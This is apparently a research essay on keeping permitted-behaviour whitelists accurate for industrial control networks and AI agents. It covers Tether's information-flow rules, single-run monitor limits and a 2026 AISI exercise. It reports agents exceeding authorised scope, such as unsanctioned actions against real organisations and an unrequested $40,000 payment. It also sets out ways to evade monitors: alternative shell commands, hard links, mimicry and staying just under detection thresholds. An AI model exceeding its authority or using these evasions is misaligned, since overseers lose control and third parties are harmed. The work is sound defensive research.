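Every kind of whitelist described so far, including a fixed list backed by an AI judge, needs someone to describe permitted behaviour and keep the description accurate. Industrial network engineers think they can do this because their equipment is documented and seldom changes. Tiffany and colleagues think nobody can describe a general-purpose agent's permitted behaviour in advance. Designers of fixed filters such as NOMOS reply, in effect, that an agent's tools can stay the same even when its tasks vary.

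### Rules from the manufacturers' documents

Writing the rules by hand is slow, and Nweke listed this as an unsolved problem. In *Specification Mining for Intrusion Detection in Networked Control Systems* (2016), Caselli, Zambon and colleagues automated much of the work for BACnet, a protocol for heating, ventilation and lighting controllers.

A BACnet device appears on the network as a set of objects, such as a temperature reading or a fan setting, whose properties other machines can read or write. Manufacturers publish a conformance statement for each model, listing the object types and services it supports. Installers may also keep a spreadsheet of the objects in a building. Caselli and colleagues' software identified the devices from their traffic, looked up these documents, turned them into rules and compared later traffic with those rules.

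A device gets rules only if the software can identify its model, find a document for that model and extract the facts from it, so the rules may cover only part of a network.

In tests on working buildings at the University of Twente and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the method's alarms revealed mistakes in process control and potentially dangerous misconfigurations. A detector trained on the same traffic would probably have learned to treat those faults as normal.

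The method also makes some maintenance easy. If staff replace a controller, the software can look up the new model. But a conformance statement describes everything a model can do, which is usually more than one building needs.

### Training data, tuning and a changing plant

Where documents are missing, engineers can derive a description of permitted behaviour from recordings. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the results depend on the training data and the detector's settings.

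The first method tested was a random forest trained on labelled attacks against a gas pipeline. It caught 98.7 percent of the attack packets in the test when its training data included about 48,000 attack packets, but about 44 percent when the data included 5,000. Collecting tens of thousands of attack packets at a working plant would be expensive and risky. The forest needed only three examples to detect an attack that used an otherwise unused function code, but a whitelist catches that kind of attack without training.

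Detectors that learn from normal operation avoid this problem, but engineers can't easily tell beforehand how long to record. On one water testbed, a detector that searches for invariants did about as well with a quarter of the recording as with all of it, but on a second testbed it needed nearly the whole recording. Performance often dropped suddenly as the researchers removed data, which suggests that the detector had lost its only example of some event.

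Detectors also differed in how much their settings mattered. Wolsing and colleagues tried 10,000 random combinations of settings for each of two detectors on the SWaT water data. They scored each combination by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. MinMax, the simple range check, had a median score of 0.80 and a best score of 0.82, so almost any sensible margin would do. TABOR, a more complex detector, had a median of 0.15 and a best of 0.79. An engineer with no recorded attacks to test against would struggle to find good settings for TABOR.

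Copying settings from another plant doesn't solve this. The ten best combinations of settings from each dataset did no better on average than random ones when applied to the other datasets.

Written rules need less tuning, although Sen and colleagues had to adjust their limit on round-trip time before the false alarms stopped. The larger gap in the evidence is how long a description of permitted behaviour stays accurate. A trained model can become wrong as machines wear out and operators change how they run them. Wolsing and colleagues mention this problem but do not measure it, so their results show only how hard it is to obtain a good description.

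### A thousand false alarms a day

A description that is slightly wrong can still produce a great many false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a network carries one million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches all ten and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the rest:

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The operator receives about 1,010 alarms, and about 1 percent of them are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

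dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of events that are malicious, d is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate. Better detection can't help here, since d is already 1. To make even half the alarms real, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 percent.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the day's alarms take about 84 hours, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Those people may well stop looking closely before they reach a real attack.

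The calculation treats every alarm as a separate problem, which is too pessimistic for a whitelist on a stable network. A backup server that takes over from the main one may cause hundreds of alarms, but an engineer can remove them all with one new rule. The amount of maintenance depends on how many distinct causes there are and how often new ones appear. On a network that changes every day, engineers have to keep updating the rules.

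### When a false alarm stops the work

If the same software blocks events instead of reporting them, it stops a thousand legitimate actions a day. Some of these, such as commands to circuit breakers, can't wait for someone to review them.

At these rates, blocking does have the advantage of stopping the ten malicious events without anyone having to find them among the thousand harmless ones.

The rate also means something different for a task than for a single action. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls to finish a task, and the filter wrongly blocks each one with a probability of 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is

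1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

A filter that allows 99.9 percent of harmless calls makes one task in twenty fail if the agent can't recover from a block.

In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) expect most blocks in real use to fall on harmless actions, for the same reason that most alarms are false. Each such block gives somebody a reason to ask for an exception, and the list slowly permits more as exceptions are added.

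Many companies seem not to have reached this problem yet. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), which the security company Netskope distributes, reports that 91 percent of organisations find out what an agent did only afterwards. Only 23 percent enforce their AI security rules at the point of action.

### A job that changes with each request

The shop owner's agent had a different task on Tuesday than on Monday, but a task can also change in the middle of a conversation.

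Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to go to issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their projects, and comment that the work is done. The tightest useful policy allows the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires no writing.

The software could clear the agent's context and write a fresh policy. This is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the software keeps the context, the new policy has to take effect while that context may still contain text from strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this an open problem and suggest policy languages that let software calculate how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges.

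A policy can also become too narrow during a single request. While summarising issue 745, the agent may discover that the issue depends on another and sensibly decide to read both. Injected text could cause the same extra step. The two cases differ in what prompted the step and how far it takes the agent from the task, but neither is visible in the call itself.

In these examples, a list that is both fixed and tight fails. They don't rule out writing down the permitted behaviour, since Sapien's agents completed nearly as many tasks under a policy written for each request. But maintenance then means a model writing a new list for every task, with a chance of error each time, instead of an engineer updating one list a few times a year.

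### Narrow tools and broad ones

A developer can recover some of an industrial network's stability by giving the agent narrow tools. For example, the two arguments of `send_money(recipient, amount)` describe nearly everything that matters about a payment. A rule about those arguments stays correct however the model phrases its reasoning, and nobody has to revise it when a better model is introduced.

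A general shell takes one argument, a command string. The command may start a program whose effects depend on other files, variables, or a script the agent wrote a minute earlier. If the command is `python pay.py`, a rule about the string can't limit the payment amount, because the amount isn't in the string.

Browser agents have a similar problem. Many of their tools only click on the screen or press keys, and the meaning of a click depends on what the page shows. After a redesign, a rule that permits a click at one position may break or permit a different action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a sandbox called ceLLMate that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the website. For example, a message that posts a comment on issue 745 has a clear meaning wherever the button appears on the page.

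Someone has to build a narrow tool for every operation the agent needs, and an agent that writes software needs thousands of operations that ordinary programs already provide through the shell. The breadth of the tool therefore matters more than the fact that an AI uses it, and in this respect the refund agent is closer to a solar inverter than to a coding agent.

### One intention, two kinds of tool

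Sistla and colleagues show what happens to a rule when only the tool changes. A company keeps its inventory in the file `data/servers.csv`. The agent may read the inventory and may upload a status report, `scratch/report.txt`, to an outside website, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent does three things:

1. It uploads the report.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
3. It uploads the report again.

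The first and third commands are identical, so no stateless rule can permit one and block the other.

Dogwood, an AWS rule language that extends Cedar, can refer to past events. If the agent has separate tools for copying, writing and uploading files, a Dogwood rule can forbid uploading any copy of the inventory that has not been rewritten. The copying tool takes its source and destination as arguments, so the rule blocks the third step and permits the first.

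When an agent uses a general shell, the record contains only command strings. Dogwood can match a past command only by its exact text, so the rule has to specify `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt`. An agent that runs `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` instead gets the same result and evades the rule.

Even the rule over separate tools is exact only for a direct copy. By default, it looks back at most 24 hours, and it misses an inventory that passed through a temporary file. A second rule can cover two copies in a row, and a third rule three. If there are m ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to k copies takes

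m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three ways and three copies, that is already 39. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a harmless report made from a public template.

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, keeps a label on each file instead. In simplified form, its rules for this example are

copy(f, g): label(g) becomes label(f)

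upload(f) is allowed ⇔ label(f) = Public

The inventory starts with the label "Sensitive", and every copy inherits that label. The table compares how the three approaches handle the agent's attempt to upload the result.

| What the agent did first | Dogwood, separate file tools | Dogwood, shell commands | Tether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Copied the inventory with the command named in the rule | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
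| Copied it with a different command | Does not arise | Allowed | Blocked |
| Copied it through a temporary file | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Copied it more than 24 hours earlier | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |

Tether determines what a shell command does by running it on a disposable layer over the file system and recording its system calls, which Sekar and Uppuluri also intercepted. A proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as "copy" and "upload", and checks them against its rules. If the rules permit every action, the file changes become permanent and the requests go out. Otherwise Tether discards both the changes and the requests.

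AWS has narrowed the gap with Strands Box, a shell that records which files each of its own commands reads and writes. Other programs, such as the archiving tool `tar`, still leave no such record.

### The harmless runs that Tether blocked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, using only runs whose actions Tether could trace. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs (4.7 percent). On the same runs, Claude Code's auto mode with its default rules caught 91.6 percent of the attacks and blocked 9.7 percent of the ordinary runs.

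| Why Tether blocked an ordinary run | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent edited a protected file, which the task had not asked for | 50 |
| A broad search opened files marked secret or sensitive | 17 |
| The agent contacted a website the task had not declared | 7 |

Sistla and colleagues consider the blocks in the first and last rows correct, and suggest that Tether could ask the user in such cases. That is reasonable when the agent was only testing whether it could edit the file. But some of the edits were part of installing a package, which can change the system's list of users. A person who asks for the package may not know this, so the gap in the specification was hard to foresee.

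The 17 searches have a different cause. A command that looks for a word in every file also opens the secret ones. Tether can't determine whether the agent used their contents, so it treats them as used.

The 4.7 percent is probably optimistic for new work. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tested them on benchmark runs, and the model revised them until they no longer blocked too many harmless runs. The final policy has 24 rules and long lists of paths and exceptions. The researchers also used the task descriptions to adjust file labels and permitted websites for individual tasks. A company would have to keep making these adjustments as its projects changed.

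The translation from system calls to actions also needs maintenance. An agent instructed to get around an early version of Tether succeeded in 40 percent of attempts, partly because the software overlooked hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. Each failure had a specific cause that a programmer could fix, which is an advantage over a learned judge.

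Sistla and colleagues compare the work to SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux whose practical policies took about five years of effort. Language models can now draft rules much faster, but they can't shorten the wait for a rare but legitimate event, such as a yearly audit, that shows a rule is wrong.

### Permissions that nobody has written

Surveys suggest that many companies have given agents authority without first defining it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, October 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Eighty-four percent claimed to see how AI uses their systems, but only 49 percent could see and audit every action an agent takes.

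Illumio, which sells software that limits what systems can reach, published the survey reported in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). In the survey, 25 percent of respondents named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Twenty-six percent were comfortable letting AI grant or revoke access permissions without supervision, which could let an agent control the whitelist itself.

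Other surveys point the same way:

- Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at large companies about five types of AI. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, between 54 and 59 percent, depending on the type, said it could act without routine review.
- Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for the security vendor Cequence. Cequence reports that 94 percent were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent set agents up with the minimum. TechInformed adds that 65 percent had seen an agent act outside its intended scope.
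- In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15 percent said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. An agent without an owner has nobody to update its rules.

Several of these surveys come from companies that sell a remedy, and managers' answers may not match what their software does. The surveys are still good evidence that written limits are uncommon, but they are weak evidence that such limits are impossible, because a company that never wrote a list can't have found out whether it could keep the list up to date.

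Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, gives an explanation that fits both views. It is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt a useful one. Companies therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but he says "that day rarely comes".

### Records from long deployments

Replaying recordings can't show how well a specification works over time. The closest evidence is Barbosa and colleagues' 86 days of traffic from one utility, but their whitelist didn't block anything. A better test would run a filter on real work for at least a year and record every rule change, wrongful block and override.

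Recording when rules change would directly test the claim that permitted behaviour is stable. If it holds, changes on an industrial network should cluster around planned work, such as installing a new controller, and changes for an agent with a few narrow tools should become rare after the first months. If a coding agent needed as many new rules in the twelfth month as in the second, that would strongly support Tiffany and colleagues' view that fixed rules don't suit coding agents.

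The easiest way to reduce wrongful blocks is to permit more, so a lower count may not mean the rules have improved. The record should therefore also show whether each change loosened or tightened them. Software can check this for some policies, as Progent's solver does by comparing a revised policy with the current one.

Overrides need a follow-up to check whether the approved action was harmless. If nearly all the approved actions were harmless, the rule was too strict. If people approved harmful actions about as readily as harmless ones, they had probably stopped reading the requests, and the filter was no longer providing much protection.

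## Can misuse inside the rules be told from normal use?

Even a perfectly up-to-date whitelist lets an intruder at the operator's workstation set the solar inverter to 0 kW at noon, because operators send the same command before maintenance. Researchers disagree about how much misuse is like this. Someone can write a rule to separate a harmful action from a legitimate one if the monitor can see a difference between them, but not otherwise.

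### Two commands that look the same

Let t be a piece of behaviour, such as one command or a whole session, and let v(t) be everything the monitor sees of it. A deterministic detector D takes v(t) and returns either "alarm" or "no alarm". For a harmful behaviour m and a legitimate behaviour l,

v(m) = v(l) ⇒ D(v(m)) = D(v(l))

The detector flags both m and l or neither, so it can't catch m without raising a false alarm whenever l occurs. More training data or a larger model can't change this, because it holds for any detector D that uses only v. Deciding at random doesn't help either, since the detector would then flag m and l with the same probability.

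The ten false measurements that Sen and colleagues' detector missed fit this description. A grid in a slightly different state would have produced the same packets during normal operation.

The argument doesn't establish how common such pairs are, which depends on v. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a similar "view function" for AI agents. A tool receives only its own messages, while the monitor receives the whole record. A payment tool that receives one `send_money` call may therefore be unable to distinguish a refund from a theft, even when the rest of the record makes the difference obvious. Even the whole record omits some facts, such as who is at the keyboard.

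Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, showed that attackers can also deliberately make an attack resemble a program's permitted behaviour. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, replied that such attacks can be a serious threat but matter no more than false alarms and the overall range of attacks a detector covers. This is a fair warning about priorities, but it doesn't make mimicry attacks easier to detect.

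### When the evidence overlaps

Harmful and legitimate behaviour often overlap without matching exactly. An observation is then evidence of an attack to the extent that attacks produce it more often than ordinary work does. The likelihood ratio measures this:

L = P(v | harmful) / P(v | legitimate)

Multiplying the odds of an attack before the observation by L gives the odds after it.

Suppose one command in 100,000 is malicious. Half of the malicious commands set an inverter to zero at noon, and so does one legitimate command in 200. The likelihood ratio L is then 0.5/0.005 = 100. Seeing such a command raises the odds that it is malicious only from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, so an operator would have to investigate about a thousand of these commands to find one attack.

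Suppose the monitor can also read the maintenance schedule, and that 2 percent of genuine zero commands have no work order, compared with 95 percent of the intruder's. A missing work order then multiplies the odds of an attack by a further 47.5, so about one in 22 zero commands without a work order is an attack. Somebody could reasonably phone the site about each of these commands. This check only works if the intruder can't create a work order.

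The overlap also sets a limit on every detector that uses v:

share of attacks missed + share of legitimate actions flagged ≥ Σ min(P(v | harmful), P(v | legitimate))

If the sum over all possible observations equals 0.9, a detector that flags 1 percent of legitimate actions can catch at most 11 percent of attacks.

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases in which an agent either did what the user had authorised, such as paying Alice, or did the unauthorised equivalent, such as paying Mallory. One of the monitors they tested, AgentWatcher, applies written rules to the text that influenced the agent. It separated authorised from unauthorised actions when outside text agreed with the user, but flagged both when outside text contradicted the user. An alarm that goes off equally often for both kinds of action has a likelihood ratio of 1, so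 it doesn't help tell them apart.

Another system, AttriGuard, checks whether the agent would still make a tool call if outside text had less influence. It blocked 47.1 percent of the authorised actions and 36.3 percent of the unauthorised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The actions in these failures may still be distinguishable. Alice and Mallory are different recipients, so a rule that compared the recipient with the user's request could separate them. But an honest payment also depends on outside text when a banking tool supplies Alice's account number. Ahad and colleagues scored how much each action relied on outside text compared with the user's request. Moving a needed value from the request to a legitimate tool result made the score more like an attack's in all 24 cases. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an unauthorised action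 did.

A detector can therefore make two actions look alike by discarding the information that separates them. It is worth checking whether v(m) and v(l) match, or whether the detector has reduced them to the same score, before concluding that misuse is undetectable.

### Observe more, permit less or ask someone else

When v(m) and v(l) match, there are three remedies. The monitor can observe more, so that the two no longer match. Stricter rules can block both m and l. Or someone who knows which is legitimate can confirm it through a channel the attacker doesn't control.

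For the inverter, observing more could mean reading work orders or checking whether the operator whose login sent the command has entered the building. For the refund agent, it means reading the payment history, which shows whose account is about to receive the 40 euros.

*SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared checking a model's text with checking its actions. The researchers ran 600 adversarial tasks on five models under four sets of prompt instructions. One test judged whether the model's text went along with the attack, and another tracked changes to files, emails and databases in a sandbox. Of the 347 cases of harm in the sandbox, 291 (84 percent) came from tasks where the model had passed the text check. The two tests used separate runs, so some of the gap may come from models behaving differently between runs. Even so, a monitor that reads only a model's text would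 probably miss many harmful actions.

Each new source of evidence gives an attacker something else to corrupt. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a verified filter for agents, notes that a compromised directory can return a wrong address even if the filter follows its lookup rule correctly.

The simplest remedy is to permit less, though this hinders some legitimate work. The grid operator could forbid remote zero commands in daylight, but every technician would then have to switch the inverter off on site. The shop owner could use the database constraint on refunds per account, which is much less disruptive because it only affects customers who have closed their accounts or have another good reason to be repaid elsewhere.

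Requiring confirmation still allows legitimate actions. A second operator at another site could approve the zero command after calling the maintenance crew, and the shop owner could approve Anna's refund in a phone app that shows the account and the amount. The approval has to cover exactly what will run. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the software ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete tool call, so changing any argument cancels the approval.

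A confirmation box on the operator's screen adds little protection if the intruder controls that screen. Likewise, the refund agent shouldn't write the summary that the owner approves, because injected text could make it describe the stranger's account as Anna's. The owner also needs information that the filter doesn't have. If the owner wouldn't recognize Anna's account number, the app should show the original payment next to the refund.

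### What a monitor of one execution can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching one execution of a program and stopping it before it violates the policy. The result covers firewalls and most operating system security mechanisms, and it also applies to an action filter that checks tool calls in order.

Such a policy must meet three conditions:

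1. It judges each execution on its own, without comparing it with others.
2. If it rejects the beginning of an execution, it rejects every continuation, because the monitor can't count on later steps to put things right.
3. If it rejects an execution, it does so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no transition for sending a message, so the monitor stops any program that tries to send one.

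Access control meets the conditions, but a guarantee that something good will eventually happen doesn't. Schneider describes a shop that takes payment for a service. After a customer pays, a monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it can't stop the shop from doing nothing. For the same reason, Sapien could not make the agent pay Anna.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but not all of them. For example, "nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot stop the clock to enforce it. Basin et al. (2012) refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A passive detector on an industrial network can observe commands but cannot control them.

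Schneider's monitors cannot take intent into account because, by definition, they use only the steps of the execution. If an operator and an intruder produce the same steps, the monitor must accept both or reject both.

Misuse by someone with valid access may still be detectable, because Schneider leaves open what counts as a step. If the record includes the work order or the second operator's approval, a rule can require it, and that rule is an ordinary safety property. The rule checks only that evidence about intent is present, and an attacker may be able to fake that evidence.

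Schneider also warns that a monitor can enforce a stricter policy in place of the intended one, but may then forbid legitimate executions or, in the extreme case, all executions. This is the "permit less" remedy again, with the same drawback.

### Misuse that appears only across two runs

Some policies fail Schneider's first condition because they concern what a program would have done in other circumstances. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this point to AI agents.

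In their example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The assistant may reveal when the user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In another, the same period is a confidential job interview, everything else is identical, and the assistant offers Wednesday. Either offer is fine by itself, but the difference between them shows that the choice depended on the interview, so a colleague might be able to infer something from the day offered.

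For any two runs, the policy requires:

same request ∧ same free times ⇒ same offer

Every run satisfies the policy when compared with itself, so a single run never violates it. This means no monitor that sees one run at a time can detect a violation without sometimes raising false alarms. Such a monitor could block every offer made after the assistant has read why the user is busy, but that would block honest offers too.

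Misuse is harder to tell from normal use when agents choose partly at random. For any single offer, Pandey and colleagues can construct a safe agent that picks it by chance and a leaky agent that picks it because of the interview. Comparing many runs gives statistical evidence of a leak, but not proof.

They also showed nine language models the actions from one such pair of runs. The models approved nearly every action when they judged each one separately, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs.

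This impossibility applies to a fairly narrow kind of misuse, however. Pandey and colleagues sorted authorisation failures into eight classes, and the best monitor of a single run could cover seven of them, though for one of the seven it had to accept some false alarms. In a test of a failure that such a monitor could cover, a live agent combined permitted steps in a way that broke the user's limits on consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that took the combination into account eliminated the failure, while one that checked only whether each step fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference.

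### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, several people opened circuit breakers remotely, using either administration tools already in place or control-system software over a remote connection. The companies believed the intruders had obtained valid credentials beforehand.

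SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that the intruders used the operators' own control screens to take at least 27 substations offline. Malicious software on the networks helped them get in and delayed the repairs, but it didn't open the breakers. SANS and E-ISAC therefore conclude that application whitelisting, which restricts the programs a computer may run, would not have prevented the outage.

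A whitelist of commands would have had the same trouble with each breaker command sent from a real workstation, because each was the right type of command from the right machine, and operators open breakers all the time.

Other rules might have helped. In at least one case, the intruders used an unauthorised client instead of an operator's workstation. If that client had its own network address, a rule allowing commands only from listed machines would have exposed it. A limit on how many substations one workstation can switch off in an hour would also have applied, as would a limit on the total load disconnected, like the one in Rafy's filter. Operators sometimes have to cut off many customers quickly to save the rest of the grid, so such limits would need an emergency override approved by someone outside the affected control room.

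SANS and E-ISAC suggest two such measures: requiring the operator to confirm an action, and limiting each workstation to its own area, so that an intruder who controls the workstation for the eastern breakers can't open the western ones. Confirmation on the same screen would have done little to stop the intruders, because they had locked the operators out of their workstations. Separate areas would have limited the damage from each hijacked workstation. SANS and E-ISAC expect attackers to respond by sending commands directly to the equipment, and defenders would then need authentication on the network.

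In Ukraine, the individual commands probably couldn't be told from normal use, but the whole sequence could. It is uncertain how early a rule would have raised an alarm. CISA relied on interviews because its team couldn't independently review the technical evidence, and SANS and E-ISAC note that no recordings of the network traffic were available.

### The UK exercise in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm as a result of the actions.

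No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had left internet access open so the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, in which an agent can do more than anyone meant to authorise, rather than a containment failure, in which it defeats a security control.

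A narrower whitelist, of permitted network addresses, would have applied here. The challenge took place on a simulated network, so the monitor could have detected traffic to a real organisation from its destination alone, without guessing the agent's intent. Hostile behaviour was part of the assignment, so an AI judge might have found it hard to tell an attack on a real target from one on a simulated target by its style.

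GitHub, one of the sites where the agents acted, also hosts many of the tools such a test might require. A whitelist that permitted the whole site would have let an agent download tools but also post messages to strangers. AISI could have allowed downloads and blocked posting, or copied the necessary tools into the sandbox in advance and closed the connection.

AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. It admits that the agents had no specific instruction to stay off the open internet. The exercise is therefore good evidence that capable agents will use permissions nobody meant them to use, but weak evidence that whitelists can't prevent this. The rate of ten runs in 122 is not an estimate for ordinary products, because AISI chose unusually permissive conditions and some tasks were misconfigured.

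### A missing rule or a missing difference

The two events suggest testing any misuse that gets through by checking whether a legitimate action would have produced the same record. If so, no rule over that record could have caught the misuse without also raising a false alarm on the legitimate action. Otherwise, a better rule might have caught it.

By this test, the UK exercise mostly lacked a rule. In the NOMOS case, an agent sent $40,000 to a known payee after the user had only asked a question. That case also lacked a rule, since the record contained no request to pay anybody. *Agenra* notes that a filter can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy, although a separate check of whether the task was done correctly may reveal the omission.

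The intruder's single zero command lacks a visible difference, unless the monitor gets evidence from outside the network.

Most of the attacks that Sapien did not stop, such as the false interview summary, fall between these cases. Their records differ from those of normal use, but nobody knows how to write the difference as an exact rule. An AI judge may help here, though it could not tell misuse from normal use if the two records were identical.

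In reporting Tether's perfect score, Sistla and colleagues similarly excluded what they call purely semantic attacks, which violate no rule about how data moves through the system. They argued that no formal guardrail could prevent these attacks without sacrificing useful work. That is reasonable for a monitor of system calls, but a monitor with access to the user's request and the text of the files might still succeed.

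### An experiment with matched pairs

The share of misuse in each group is an empirical question, and matched pairs like those of Ahad and colleagues could answer it. Researchers would need a collection of harmful actions that existing rules permit. These could come from incident records and from testers who control an agent or an operator's workstation. For each one, somebody who does the job would carry out the most similar legitimate task they could think of. The experiment would then proceed as follows:

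1. Record both members of each pair in increasing detail, starting with the action alone, then adding the history, the request and the sources of the data, and finally outside records such as work orders.
2. Give rule writers half of the pairs and let them improve the rules.
3. Test the new rules on the other half and on several weeks of ordinary work. A rule succeeds on a pair only if it blocks the harmful action and permits the legitimate one, and the rules as a whole must stay below an agreed false-alarm rate.
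4. Show the remaining pairs to experienced staff and AI judges, without labels, and ask which action is harmful.

Reviewers who can't see any difference will still guess correctly half the time. If they choose correctly in a share c of the pairs, they have recognised the difference in a share of only about 2c − 1.

Suppose there are 200 test pairs and the new rules succeed on 90. Reviewers choose correctly in 77 of the other 110, or 70 percent, so they recognised about 40 percent of them, or 44 pairs. The results would be:

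| What would have separated the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A better rule | 90 | 45% |
| Somebody who understands the content | 44 | 22% |
| Nothing that the reviewers could find in the record | 66 | 33% |

Repeating the test at each level of detail would show how much each extra source of evidence helps. If work orders reduced the last row from 66 pairs to 20, a grid operator would have a strong reason to connect the maintenance schedule to the detector. Pandey and colleagues' software could help with part of this. It takes an agent's tools, its policy and a description of what the monitor observes, searches for the shortest permitted behaviour that violates the policy, and identifies the observation that would reveal that behaviour.

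The shares would depend heavily on which harmful actions were collected. Past incidents would probably make rules look good, because many past attackers had no reason to hide from rules that didn't exist. The researchers should therefore let the testers study the improved rules and try again. If the testers can easily switch to harmful actions that exactly match legitimate ones, the share that a better rule could catch will fall with each round, and defenders should plan for the figure from the last round.

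## How much harm can be done inside the limits?

An attack that no rule catches may still do little damage. Sen and colleagues argued this about their power grid but did not measure it. Other defenders accept that a patient attacker will avoid every alarm, and value limits mainly because they restrict what that attacker can do.

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assume an attacker who knows the detector's model and thresholds and always stays just below those thresholds. If an engineer lowers a threshold, the attacker adjusts, so the detector catches no attacks at any setting. The share of attacks caught, the usual score for a detector, therefore can't show how much harm is possible inside the limits.

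They instead measure how far the attacker can push a critical quantity, such as a tank's water level, in a given time without triggering an alarm. They plot this against the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less damage at the same false alarm rate.

### Residuals and running totals

These detectors predict each sensor reading from earlier readings and from the commands sent to the equipment. The residual r is the difference between the reading y and the prediction ŷ:

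r = y − ŷ

The simplest test raises an alarm when the size of the residual, |r|, exceeds a threshold. This test is stateless, so an attacker can add an error just under the threshold to every reading.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total S. After each reading, the software updates it:

S becomes max(0, S + |r| − b)

If S exceeds a threshold T, the software raises an alarm and resets S to zero. The allowance b is slightly larger than the average |r| in normal operation, so S usually stays near zero. An attacker can push S up to T once without triggering an alarm, but after that each reading can be off by only b.

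Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) worked out what this permits in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*. Over n readings, the undetected errors can add up to at most

T + nb

With the stateless test, they can add up to n times the threshold.

### One hour in a water tank

In Urbina and colleagues' test plant, a controller closes a tank's inlet when the water reaches 80 cm, and the tank overflows at 110 cm. False readings have to be 30 cm below the true level to cause an overflow.

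Suppose the tank fills at 1 cm a minute and the detector checks one reading a minute. The detector predicts each reading from the previous one and the known flows. If the previous reading was false, the prediction is wrong by the same amount, so the errors accumulate.

A detector that tolerates an error of 1 cm per reading allows a lag of 60 cm in an hour, and the tank could overflow after 30 minutes. With a tolerance of 0.5 cm, the lag reaches 30 cm in an hour, just enough to fill the tank. A CUSUM test with b = 0.3 cm and T = 3 cm allows a lag of 3 + 60 × 0.3 = 21 cm in an hour.

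The number of false alarms depends on how much the residuals vary when nothing is wrong. The table assumes independent, normally distributed residuals with a standard deviation of 0.3 cm.

| Test | Lag allowed in an hour | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 1 cm per reading | 60 cm | About 1 a day |
| Tolerance of 0.5 cm per reading | 30 cm | About 140 a day |
| CUSUM, b = 0.3 cm, T = 3 cm | 21 cm | Less than 1 a week |

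Halving the tolerance halves the lag but causes more than a hundred times as many false alarms. CUSUM does better on both counts because ordinary errors are sometimes large but seldom stay large.

An engineer can't reduce b much further, though, because the average size of the residual in this example is 0.24 cm. If b were smaller than that, the total would climb by itself and keep setting off alarms. Even a well-tuned CUSUM test would therefore allow a lag of about 14 cm an hour, unless the engineer found a better sensor or model.

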